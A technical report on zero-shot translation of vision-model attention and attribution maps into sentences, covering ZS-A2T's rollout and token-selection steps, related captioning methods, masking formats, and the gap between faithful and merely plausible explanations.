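# Translating a neural network's attention maps into words without training, and where the translations mislead

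## What does it mean to translate an attention map into words?

An attention map is a grid of scores over an image. It shows which parts of the image a neural network weighted heavily in producing an answer. Translating the map into words means having a language model write a sentence about those parts, so that a person can read a description instead of interpreting coloured blotches.

In a made-up example, a network receives a photo of a dinner and the question "Is this a pizza?", and it answers "yes". A program extracts the network's attention scores and overlays them on the photo, highlighting the middle of the dish. A language model receives the question, the answer and some form of this map, and writes the translation: "There is melted cheese on a round crust." In this report, the task model is the network whose answer needs explaining, and the verbaliser is the language model that writes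 the translation.

The task model's job here is visual question answering. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed this task, in which a model is given an image and a free-form question about it and must produce an accurate answer in ordinary language. The dataset has about 0.76 million questions on about 0.25 million images, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" About 89% of the answers are a single word, which is a large part of why people want an explanation. An answer of "yes" doesn't show what the network picked up on, or whether it needed the image at all.

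### Attention maps and attribution maps

Most recent task models are transformers, networks that handle their input as a row of pieces called tokens. For a question the tokens are words or parts of words, and for an image they come from small square patches. Each layer updates a token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights set the proportions of the mix. The layer computes a raw score *s* for each token it could draw on, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

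*wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)*

A weight of 0.3 on a patch near the crust means that 30% of the mix comes from that patch.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, show how to turn these weights into a picture for a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text. In every layer, they take the weights from the position where the answer starts to each image token and average them over the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step inside a layer). Some models first compress the image patches into fewer tokens. For those models, they multiply the averages by a second set of weights that links the tokens back to the patches, so that each patch still gets a score.

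Raw scores can mislead, though. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open multimodal model, *See What You Are Told* (2025) found image tokens that draw high attention whatever the text is about, so a bright spot isn't necessarily evidence for anything. To correct for this kind of problem, Zhang and colleagues divide the map for the real question by the map for the instruction "Write a general description of the image". This leaves bright the regions that drew attention because of the question.

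An attribution map looks much like an attention map but is calculated differently. A network produces attention weights in the course of its ordinary run. An attribution method starts from one chosen output, say "yes", and estimates how much each part of the input contributed to it. Many methods use gradients, which measure how much the score for "yes" would move if a pixel or an internal activation changed slightly. Grad-CAM, probably the best known, weights a layer's activations by the gradient of the chosen output. Other methods change the input and measure how the output changes. In *Zero-shot Translation of Attention Patterns in VQA Models to Natural Language*, Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2023) use a map to steer a language model, a method they call ZS-A2T. They tried maps from several sources, including RISE, which blanks out random parts of the image many times and adds up the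 masks, each weighted by the probability that the model still gives to its answer.

### Where, but not what

Neither sort of map shows which feature of a highlighted region the network used. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this limit with a photo of a bird that an image classifier labels "Northern Flicker". The attribution map highlights the head, above all the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both. In another example, a network estimates the ages of three people, and the map marks the region around the eyes in all three faces. The paper's own method, which traces relevance through individual channels inside the network, pointed to large irises in the child and heavy wrinkles in the oldest face, so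 the network had quite different reasons behind nearly identical maps. Similarly, a bright middle in the map of the pizza photo fits cheese, roundness, redness or a plate about equally well.

Zhang and colleagues found a version of the same gap in four multimodal models from 2023: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. On questions about text in photos, all four concentrated their attention on the region that held the answer, in most layers, and did so about as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. A map of a misreading can therefore look like a map of a correct reading. In one case, BLIP-2 answered "ama" instead of "moma". It had attended to the right places but couldn't make out the text there, and its accuracy on the smallest text rose from 12% to 56% when the researchers added an enlarged crop of the correct region as an extra image. Location still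 matters, though. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that, on the GQA question set, models in the same series do better when they put more attention on the relevant region, and that artificially weakening this attention lowers accuracy.

People also read maps less accurately than they think. Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture, and asked non-experts to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected an answer. Participants shown maps from Integrated Gradients, a common gradient method, caught the border's influence 53.7% of the time and correctly ruled it out 49.7% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed (50%). They also reported the highest confidence of any group, around 77%. Participants shown Grad-CAM maps caught the influence more often (74.9%) but were hardly better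 at ruling it out (52.6%). With Achtibat and colleagues' own explanations, which add example images of what the network had detected, the figures were 89.1% and 72.6%.

This is one study with one planted flaw, and it showed the added "what" as pictures taken from an analysis of the network's internals. It gives a reason to want more than a map, but it is weaker evidence that a sentence would supply what the map lacks. In an earlier user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw maps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often, and colour and background less often, so a map may lead people to discount whatever it can't highlight.

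### Why nobody simply trained a translator

Training a model to describe maps in words would call for a large set of maps, each paired with a correct description. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, who put maps over text into words in *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022), knew of no dataset with such descriptions. Salewski and colleagues (2023) reported the same for visual question answering, and also thought it infeasible to train a separate translator for every way of making a map.

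A deeper obstacle seems to be that an annotator can describe what lies under the bright patch but can't know which property of it the network used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the general point that if people understood the model well enough to label its reasons, they wouldn't need the interpretation.

Zero-shot methods get around the missing data by using pretrained models as they are, with no training on example explanations. A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. By learning to do this on a huge body of text, it also picks up grammar and general knowledge, such as the fact that pizzas have crusts and cheese. The survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) treats turning technical explanation outputs into readable narratives as an ordinary use of such models.

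However, a language model can write a good-looking sentence from general knowledge alone. Given "Is this a pizza? The answer is yes because", it will supply a reason without any photo or map. In one of Salewski and colleagues' examples, the output explained an answer by saying that a person was tired, which was quite believable but referred to nothing visible in the picture. The verbaliser's language prior is what it would write from the question and answer alone, and anyone who claims that a sentence translates a map has to account for it.

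### Other texts that look like translations

Someone could skip the map and ask the task model why it answered "yes", which would give the model's own account of its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes models that answer first and then explain, explain first and then answer, or produce both together. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out steps before its answer, is also this kind of account. Sun stresses that a coherent account can still be a justification made up after the fact.

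Someone could also train a system on explanations that people wrote. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built VQA-X, a dataset of 41,817 short explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs. *Attentive Explanations* (2017), a short version of the work, describes how annotators received an image, a question and an answer, and wrote what should come after "because". They were therefore explaining why the answer is right, without considering any model's behaviour. The system that Park and colleagues trained on these texts answers "no" to "Is this a healthy meal?" for a photo of a hot dog, then mentions the hot dog and its toppings. It writes the explanation after the answer and computes a new attention map to do so. An earlier version, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), includes a case where this second map highlights different evidence from the map used to choose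 the answer.

A translation differs from both because the attention map exists before the sentence does, so anyone can check the sentence against it. Salewski and colleagues are careful not to claim that their texts are explanations.

### From model to map to text to reader

Feldhus and colleagues write the process as two functions. An explainer *e* takes the input *W* and the task model *m* and returns a map *S*; a verbaliser *v* takes the input and the map and returns a text *S*ᵥ:

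*e(W, m) = S*

*v(W, S) = S*ᵥ

The task model *m* doesn't appear in the second line, so the verbaliser gets information about the model only through the map and can't recover anything the map leaves out. ZS-A2T is a partial exception, because it also uses the task model to score how well sentences fit the image. With the reader included, the chain has three links: task model to map, map to text, and text to reader.

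Each link can fail separately. Researchers have argued longest about the first, and they disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) shows a multimodal model that answers a counting question correctly while attending mostly to the wrong image out of several. The authors interpret this as a sign that the model misunderstood the images. It is also possible that the attention map didn't capture how the model reached its answer.

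At the last link, a common measure is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the task model's output from the explanation. Success on this measure doesn't validate the whole chain. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example about explanations that help users judge whether an answer is right. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it's wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

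### Faithfulness and plausibility

That example depends on a distinction Jacovi and Goldberg draw in the same paper between faithfulness, which is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an interpretation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

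A text translated from an attention map can be faithful to the map, if it correctly reports what the map contains, or to the model, if it correctly reports what the model's answer depended on. Feldhus and colleagues call the first kind explainer-faithfulness.

Suppose the pizza in the photo sits in an open delivery box. Somebody covers the lid of the box, and the task model's answer flips to "no". Covering the cheese changes nothing. The answer, then, depended on the lid. Here is how four sentences would fare:

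| Bright region of the map | Sentence | Faithful to the map? | Faithful to the model? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | "There is melted cheese on a round crust." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cheese | "It is in a delivery box." | No | Yes, by luck | Fairly |
| Cheese | "It has pepperoni on it." (There is none.) | No | No | Yes, to someone who can't see the photo |
| Lid | "There is brown cardboard with red print." | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

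The first row is probably the most dangerous, because its sentence passes every check a reader can make with the photo and the map. The last row slightly overstates the evidence. Covering the lid shows that the lid mattered, but the network may have used the lid's square shape and ignored the print, so the where-and-what problem remains.

People asked which sentence they find best would rank the cheese sentence first and the cardboard sentence last. Such judgements measure plausibility, so Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement of quality kept out of any test of faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation for it, and they suggest that this may be the worst case of all.

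Plausibility and faithfulness can rise together, as *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found in language models' explanations of their own answers. GPT-4o rated the plausibility, and the authors warn that the sample was small. Faithfulness also has no agreed measure. Sun (2026) calls it an open validation problem, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and every test relies on some stand-in for it.

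Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no interpretation will ever be strictly faithful, because every interpretation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. For example, a method for translating attention maps might be dependable for telling whether something is a pizza but useless for telling how many slices are left.

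## How can an attention map steer a language model word by word?

In ZS-A2T, which Salewski and colleagues presented in 2023, a language model starts from a phrase such as "The answer is yes because" and lists likely next words. A program then picks one, based partly on the probability the language model gave it and partly on how well it fits the parts of the photo that the attention map marks. These steps repeat until the sentence ends. Because the language model never receives the photo or the map, the map can raise or lower the ranking of a listed word but can't add a new one.

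The experiments used models that were current in 2021 and 2022. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task model, ALBEF, a network for images and text. The verbaliser is OPT-6.7B, an open, text-only language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

### From attention weights to a masked image

For visual question answering, ALBEF has four parts. A 12-layer image encoder turns the patches of the photo into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent pieces of the input, and a 6-layer text encoder does the same for the question. A 6-layer multimodal encoder then combines the two by cross-attention, in which question tokens draw information from image patches. A decoder writes the answer, which Li and colleagues restrict to a list of 3,192 possible answers.

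ZS-A2T records the attention weights while ALBEF processes a question. Self-attention weights link patches to patches or question tokens to question tokens, and other weights link question tokens to patches. When a layer has several attention heads, ZS-A2T keeps the largest weight any head gives to each pair of tokens.

The weights of a single layer are hard to interpret, because in the upper layers every token already contains a mix of other tokens. A high weight on a patch of pizza crust may really pass on information that this patch picked up from the cheese next to it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such information back to the input. In its original form, rollout averages the heads of each layer into one matrix *W* and then computes

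*A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It represents the residual connection, a shortcut that carries each token's old content past the attention step and adds it to the new mix. Multiplying the matrices of all *L* layers gives the rollout:

*R = A(L) · … · A(2) · A(1)*

Each entry of *R* sums the contributions of all the routes by which information could have travelled from one input token to one final token. Suppose a final token took 30% of its content from the crust patch, which took 50% of its own content from the cheese patch one layer earlier. This route adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the cheese patch's score, and any other route from the cheese patch to that final token adds the product of its own shares.

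Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced the input words one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. The last layer's attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, while rollout reached 0.71. Rollout's advantage nearly vanished in a second model, a version of DistilBERT that classifies the sentiment of a text. There, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation was 0.09 for attention weights and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is also cautious, and treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, which can differ from what happens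 to the network's internal states.

ALBEF needs a more elaborate rollout because it has two kinds of tokens. ZS-A2T adapts the rules that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) set out in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For a question with *n* tokens and an image with *m* patches, the program keeps three running matrices:

- *Q*, of size *n* × *n*, tracks how the question tokens have mixed with each other.
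- *V*, of size *m* × *m*, does this for the patches.
- *C*, of size *n* × *m*, tracks how much each question token has drawn from each patch.

*Q* and *V* start as identity matrices, since every token at first contains only its own information, and *C* starts at zero. The program then goes through the layers in order and uses the attention weights *A* of each one to update the matrices:

| What the attention links | Update |
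|---|---|
| Question tokens to question tokens | *Q ← Q + A · Q* and *C ← C + A · C* |
| Patches to patches | *V ← V + A · V* |
| Question tokens to patches | *C ← C + Qᵀ · A · V* |

*Qᵀ* is *Q* with its rows and columns swapped. The rule for cross-attention accounts for the tokens on each side having already mixed with one another, so a question token that draws on the crust patch also gets whatever that patch had absorbed. Chefer and colleagues also rescale *Q* and *V* before this step, because their way of averaging the heads tends to shrink the part that a token has absorbed from others. The rescaling makes this part count as much as the token's own content.

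The cross-attention rule in the table multiplies the matrices in the order that Chefer and colleagues give. The ZS-A2T paper writes the product as *V · A · Q*, which can't be right in general. A matrix product exists only if each matrix has as many columns as the next has rows, but *V* is *m* × *m* and *A* is *n* × *m*, so *m* would have to equal *n*. In ALBEF, which Li and colleagues fine-tune on images of 384 × 384 pixels in patches of 16 × 16, *m* is 576, while a question rarely has more than a couple of dozen tokens. The order is probably a misprint, because a program that attempted this multiplication would stop with an error.

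After the last layer, ZS-A2T averages *C* over the question tokens, which leaves one score per patch. It keeps the patches that score above 200/256, or about 0.78, and blacks out everything else:

*masked image = M × image*, where *M* is 1 above the threshold and 0 elsewhere

The mask discards much of the information in the map. It keeps a patch that scores 0.79 at full brightness but removes one that scores 0.77, and the masked image doesn't show which of the remaining patches scored highest.

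### Choosing one token

The verbaliser's prompt contains a short instruction, the question and ALBEF's answer, for example "Answer and explain: Is this a pizza? The answer is yes because". OPT calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and ZS-A2T keeps the 45 most probable as candidates.

OPT then completes each candidate into a full sentence, stopping at the first full stop. If the text so far is "it has a" and the candidate is "cheese", the result might be "it has a cheese topping." OPT writes these endings without any information from the image. It draws each token only from the most probable tokens that together make up 15% of the probability. Often a single token reaches 15%, so the endings are close to the most predictable ones.

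Next comes the image-text matching. ALBEF's text encoder embeds the 45 sentences, leaving out the question and the answer, and its image encoder embeds the masked image. Two linear maps, which Li and colleagues trained to bring matching images and texts close together, project the embeddings into a shared space with 256 dimensions. The cosine similarity of a sentence and the image is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. ZS-A2T converts the 45 cosines into positive shares that add up to 1:

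*fᵢ = exp(κ · cosᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(κ · cosⱼ)*, with *κ* = 100

It then picks the candidate for which the following sum is largest, where *pᵢ* is OPT's probability for the token:

*pᵢ + β · fᵢ*, with *β* = 0.7

The program adds only the chosen token to the text. It then discards all the trial endings, gets new candidates from OPT and repeats the process.

The numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity there are only three candidates after "it has a":

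| Candidate | OPT's probability *p* | Cosine with masked image | Share *f* | *p* + 0.7*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cheese" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "large" | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| "mushroom" | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

OPT alone would have chosen "large", but "cheese" wins with a cosine advantage of only 0.02 because the temperature *κ* magnifies small differences. With *κ* = 10, the three shares would be nearly equal and the totals would be about 0.46, 0.56 and 0.33, so "large" would win. Salewski and colleagues chose *κ* by hand so that the shares were spread out roughly like OPT's probabilities, and got their better results with values between 40 and 100. They warn that a very large *κ* can damage the grammar by overriding the language model too often.

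The formula also limits the image's influence. Since *f* lies between 0 and 1, the matching can change the gap between two candidates' scores by at most 0.7. If OPT gives one token a probability above 0.85, all the others share less than 0.15, so that token wins regardless of the image. This is useful for grammar, where there's often only one sensible next word. But once a sentence has started on a stock phrase, OPT may also complete the phrase without any influence from the masked image.

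### The captioning methods behind it

ZS-A2T takes its basic idea from zero-shot image captioning, where researchers had used image-text matching to make a language model describe a picture. They scored the match with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to measure how well a text fits an image.

*ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021) combines CLIP with the language model GPT-2. For each new token, it takes the 512 most probable candidates and uses CLIP to score the sentence fragment that each would produce. It then changes GPT-2's context cache, the stored intermediate results for the earlier tokens, in five small gradient steps that raise the probability of candidates with high CLIP scores. A second term keeps the new predictions close to the original ones. GPT-2's weights stay fixed, but all these steps take time.

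Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can See*, presented a faster method called MAGIC, which does without gradients and simply adds a CLIP score to the language model's probability. With the settings for MS COCO, a standard captioning dataset, MAGIC picks the candidate with the largest

*0.9 p − 0.1 r + 2 f*

where *r* penalises tokens that are too similar to earlier ones and *f* is again a share calculated from the matching scores. MAGIC ran about 27 times as fast as ZeroCap. ZS-A2T's formula is plainly a relative of this one, down to the 45 candidates, although it drops the penalty for repetition and adds the temperature. MAGIC isn't entirely free of training, since Su and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the text of captions.

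*Socratic Models*, by Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), uses CLIP before and after the language model GPT-3 writes captions, but not to choose individual tokens. CLIP first picks the places, objects, image type and number of people that best fit the image from fixed lists, and a template puts these into a prompt. GPT-3 writes several captions from the prompt, and CLIP selects the one that best fits the image. Zeng and colleagues note that the captions often omit details such as the colour of a shirt, because the prompt contains only what CLIP picked from the lists.

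Salewski and colleagues changed this approach in two main ways. They replaced CLIP with the task model's own encoders, because CLIP might interpret the image differently from the model whose attention they wanted to translate. They also scored complete sentences, whereas ZeroCap and MAGIC score fragments.

Scoring unfinished sentences caused errors in ZeroCap. GPT-2 splits "zebra" into the tokens "zeb" and "ra", and a sentence that broke off at "zeb" was unlikely to score well with CLIP. ZeroCap therefore captioned photos of zebras as photos of striped animals. Tewel and colleagues addressed this with beam search, which develops several partial sentences in parallel. In ZS-A2T, OPT would probably complete "zeb" to "zebra" before matching. Completing the sentences also makes them more like the captions the matching encoders were trained on, which are usually complete.

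One drawback is that a candidate's score depends on an ending that OPT generates and that never appears in the output. "Cheese" could score lower than a worse word because OPT continued it with olives that aren't in the photo.

Processing these extra sentences takes time, but less than gradient steps do. On an NVIDIA V100 GPU, ZS-A2T took 7.2 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for MAGIC and 32.1 for ZeroCap.

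### Results on two sets of explanations

Nobody had a set of correct translations, so Salewski and colleagues compared ZS-A2T's sentences with explanations from two datasets. Human annotators wrote the explanations in VQA-X. GQA-REX derives its explanations from scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in an image and the relations between them. The researchers measured the overlap with several scores, including CIDEr.

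Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed this score for image captions. It first reduces words to their stems, so that "melted" and "melting" count as the same. It then lists all sequences of one to four words in the generated sentence and in each reference sentence, and weights every sequence by how often it occurs in the sentence and how rare it is in the dataset. The rarity weight is

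*log(number of images / number of images whose references contain the sequence)*

For example, if the references for 20 out of 2,000 images contain "cheese" and those for 1,000 contain "there is", then "cheese" has a rarity weight of log 100, or about 4.6, and "there is" has a weight of log 2, or about 0.7. Matching "cheese" therefore counts for much more. For each sequence length, the score is the average cosine between the weighted list for the generated sentence and the list for each reference. The final score is the average over the four lengths.

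As defined here, CIDEr can't exceed 1. Published results use a larger scale on which scores can pass 100, so they aren't percentages. Here are the CIDEr scores of the main systems:

| System | VQA-X | GQA-REX |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap with GPT-2 | 5.8 | 16.9 |
| MAGIC with OPT-6.7B | 14.7 | 48.8 |
| Socratic Models with OPT-6.7B | 19.9 | 40.5 |
| ZS-A2T with OPT-6.7B | 38.1 | 113.5 |
| System trained on explanations | 89.2 | 464.2 |

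On each dataset, ZS-A2T scored roughly twice as high as the best captioning method but less than half as high as the trained system (NLX-GPT for VQA-X and VisualBert-REX for GQA-REX). When Salewski and colleagues had ALBEF score fragments instead of whole sentences, the result on VQA-X fell from 38.1 to 28.2.

The captioning methods had one advantage in this comparison because their prompts contained the correct answer. ZS-A2T used ALBEF's answer, which was right only 57.9% of the time on GQA-REX. On the questions ALBEF got right, ZS-A2T scored 136.5.

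In other respects ZS-A2T had the advantage. The captioning methods were not designed for this task, whereas Salewski and colleagues tuned ZS-A2T's settings on a separate part of VQA-X. With a plainer prompt, its score on that dataset drops to 21.6, barely above Socratic Models, so some of its lead may come from the wording of the prompt. The map seems to contribute surprisingly little, since guiding OPT with the whole photo gives a score of 37.6.

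ALBEF's accuracy on VQA-X is suspiciously high. It answered 96.2% of the test questions correctly, but Li and colleagues report about 76% for it on the official test of visual question answering. VQA-X takes its questions from VQA v2, which Li and colleagues used to fine-tune ALBEF for this task, so ALBEF had probably already seen many of the questions with their answers. ZS-A2T would still be zero-shot, since neither model had trained on the explanations, but ALBEF's attention on familiar questions may be different from its attention on new ones.

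Some of the sentences clearly draw on both the image and OPT's general knowledge. ZS-A2T correctly mentioned a school bus that was visible in one masked image, but for another image it wrote that "a train station is the only place the train goes", which would fit any other photo of a train station equally well. Both kinds of sentence can get a high CIDEr score if the annotators happened to use similar words, and CIDEr doesn't measure faithfulness to the model either. Salewski and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness is hard to quantify here because the text comes from a pretrained language model, which fits with their reluctance to call the texts explanations.

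### Two gaps between the map and the answer

The rollout formulas don't include the answer. *Q*, *V* and *C* all come from the encoders, which finish before the decoder produces its first token. If the encoders had done exactly the same computation but the decoder had answered "no" to the pizza question, the map would be identical. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the equivalent point about image classifiers, where rollout estimates how much each patch contributed regardless of which class scored highest. In ZS-A2T, the answer affects the sentence only through OPT's prompt. A sentence that seems to give visual evidence for "yes" may therefore describe a region the model would have attended to anyway, with OPT supplying the connection to "yes".

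Chefer and colleagues had a way to avoid this. Before updating their matrices, they multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the score for the chosen output. They then set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

*A = average over heads of max(0, gradient × weight)*

An attention weight that doesn't influence "yes" drops out of the map for "yes", however large it is. ZS-A2T keeps the update rules but takes the largest weight across the heads instead, so its map is not specific to the answer. Later work still adds gradients to rollout, for example *GMAR* (2025), a variant for vision transformers.

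Salewski and colleagues also tried other maps, including several relatives of Grad-CAM and RISE, which are calculated for a particular answer. On VQA-X, these maps led to CIDEr scores between 30.1 and 33.5, compared with 38.1 for rollout. The higher score is weak evidence that rollout is closer to ALBEF's real reasons, because people who explain why an answer is right tend to mention the main objects in a photo. A map that highlights those objects would score well even if the answer depended on something else.

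The matching step also leaves out part of ALBEF. It compares the sentence and the masked image using the separate text and image encoders, without the multimodal encoder, where ALBEF relates the question to the image, or the decoder, which produces the answer. The step partly overlaps with the map, since the patch-to-patch attention comes from the same image encoder. But the cosine only measures how well a sentence fits the visible part of the photo, so it can't show whether ALBEF relied on the cheese or on the round crust.

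The matching relies partly on an earlier version of the task model. Salewski and colleagues took the projections into the shared space from ALBEF before it was fine-tuned for visual question answering. Those projections were trained with the original encoders, whose outputs may have changed during fine-tuning. This slightly weakens the case for using ALBEF over CLIP.

ALBEF also has a slower matching score that passes through the multimodal encoder. Li and colleagues use it for image search, where the cosine produces a shortlist and the slower score ranks it. On the Flickr30K dataset, this raised the average recall for finding the right image from about 91% to 94%. ZS-A2T could in principle score its 45 sentences the same way, but it would have to run the multimodal encoder for every candidate at every step. That would bring the matching closer to the layers that combine the question and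 the image, although a sentence could still fit the image perfectly without describing anything that influenced the answer.

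## How can a map be put into a prompt?

ZS-A2T keeps the map outside the language model and uses it to choose among the model's candidate words. It's simpler to put the map into the prompt and let the verbaliser write the whole text. Vision-language models such as GPT-4o can take the map as an image, but a text-only model needs it in words or numbers. Each way of converting the grid of scores loses a different part of the map.

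### Colours painted over the photo

A heatmap overlay shows the whole photo with the map painted over it, typically in red for high scores and blue for low ones. It keeps the context, the positions and roughly how the scores vary, but the paint changes how the important regions look. On the pizza photo, a red patch over pale cheese could pass for tomato sauce. The prompt also has to include a key so that the verbaliser can interpret the colours.

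*LangXAI* (Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, 2024) is an early tool that has GPT-4 Vision describe such maps. The user uploads a photo and picks a task and a method for calculating the map. GPT-4 Vision then gets the photo, the map, the task model's top answer and the correct answer. The prompt has it compare the map with the photo, the map with the task model's answer, and that answer with the correct one. The original photo shows whatever the map's colours hide, but it also lets GPT-4 Vision write a sensible explanation without using the map.

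The evaluation can't show whether this happened. One expert wrote reference texts for five samples in each of three tasks (classifying images, outlining regions and detecting objects), 15 in total. The researchers relied mainly on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their embeddings, and reported scores of 0.93, 0.86 and 0.91. Unless it is rescaled, BERTScore tends to be high even for English sentences that have little in common. BLEU, which counts exact matches of words and phrases, was between 0.26 and 0.30.

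Nguyen, Clement and colleagues also didn't report scores for texts written without the map or with the map of a different photo. Without such a baseline, the score of 0.93 only shows that GPT-4 Vision wrote roughly what an expert would write. The paper describes the result as enhanced plausibility, which seems about right.

### Masks, hard and soft

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, worry that an overlay can hide important features of an object. They leave the high-scoring regions as they are and darken the rest of the photo. ZS-A2T does this with a hard mask, which either keeps a patch or blacks it out. Their soft mask dims the photo gradually:

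*M = 1 / (1 + exp(α · (β − v)))*

Here *v* is a cell's score on a map scaled from 0 to 1, and *M* is the share of its brightness that the cell keeps. A cell that scores exactly *β*, the midpoint, keeps half its brightness. The steepness *α* controls how abruptly the image changes from black to visible.

With *α* = 25 and *β* = 0.4, a cell that scores 0.5 gives exp(25 × (0.4 − 0.5)) = exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.082, so it keeps 1/1.082, or about 92%, of its brightness. A cell that scores 0.3 keeps only 8%. ZS-A2T's threshold of 0.78 would hide both cells.

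Suppose the map of the pizza photo gives 0.9 to the cheese, 0.7 to the crust, 0.5 to the lid of the delivery box and 0.3 to the tablecloth. This is how much of each region would remain visible under three settings from the paper and under ZS-A2T's threshold:

| Region | Score | *α* = 25, *β* = 0.4 | *α* = 15, *β* = 0.6 | *α* = 25, *β* = 0.7 | Hard mask at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.9 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
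| Crust | 0.7 | 100% | 82% | 50% | 0% |
| Lid | 0.5 | 92% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Tablecloth | 0.3 | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The map is the same in every column, but a verbaliser could describe a pizza in a delivery box from the leftmost setting and only cheese from the hard mask. A reader who doesn't know which setting produced the translation could easily mistake this difference for a fact about the task model.

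A soft mask preserves some of the differences between scores, but the verbaliser receives them multiplied by the photo's original brightness. A dark object with a high score can therefore look the same as a pale object with a low one.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues also assume that the visible regions should contain enough evidence to justify the task model's answer, and that a lack of evidence may point to a problem with the model. This seems risky, because a strict mask can also hide evidence the model used. If a verbaliser can't recognise a pizza from a patch of cheese, the crust and the lid may also have contributed to the task model's answer but scored just below the cut-off.

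### Does a mask work better than an overlay?

In the same paper, the researchers compared the two formats on 200 randomly collected images, using Grad-CAM maps from two image classifiers, ResNet18 and MaxViT. The verbalisers were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. Each wrote a few sentences explaining whether the classifier had focused on the right object, and gave a score from 0 to 5. The researchers also scored the maps themselves, and rejected any verbaliser's text that contained false information, didn't match the predicted object or didn't fit its own score.

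| Verbaliser | Format | Correlation with the researchers' scores | Texts judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Overlay | 0.41 | 54.22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mask | 0.50 | 79.41% |
| GPT-4o mini | Overlay | 0.53 | 75.62% |
| GPT-4o mini | Mask | 0.54 | 85.58% |

Masks led to more acceptable texts from both models, but the gain was much larger for Gemini, and GPT-4o mini's scores hardly changed. The researchers' scores correlated with each other at 0.71 on average, so both formats had room for improvement.

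I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gain.

The judges had designed the masked format themselves. Unlike the masked prompt, the overlay prompt had to explain warm and cool colours, and it worded the scoring scale differently. Wording alone may not matter much, since a shorter and a longer version of the prompt only moved Gemini's correlation from 0.50 to 0.52 and 0.53, but the researchers didn't repeat that check for acceptability. Also, none of the four percentages can come from exactly 200 texts, because each text would count for 0.5%.

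Acceptability is also closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The map often marks the predicted object, and in those cases a verbaliser could write an acceptable text from the label alone.

The mask's settings seem to matter at least as much as the format. Raising the midpoint *β* from 0.4 to 0.6 increased Gemini's correlation from 0.50 to 0.64, whereas switching from overlay to mask had added 0.09. The paper's table gives the steepness for the better setting as 15, but its text gives 25. The researchers compared the settings on the same images as in the original test, so 0.64 may be somewhat too high.

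*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for getting Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B to describe single features inside an image encoder. A feature here is a direction in the encoder's internal representation that stands for something like "branches" or "stripes". In one method, the language model receives the five images that activate the feature most, either as overlays or with the inactive patches hidden. In another, it receives a blank image while the researchers artificially switch the feature on.

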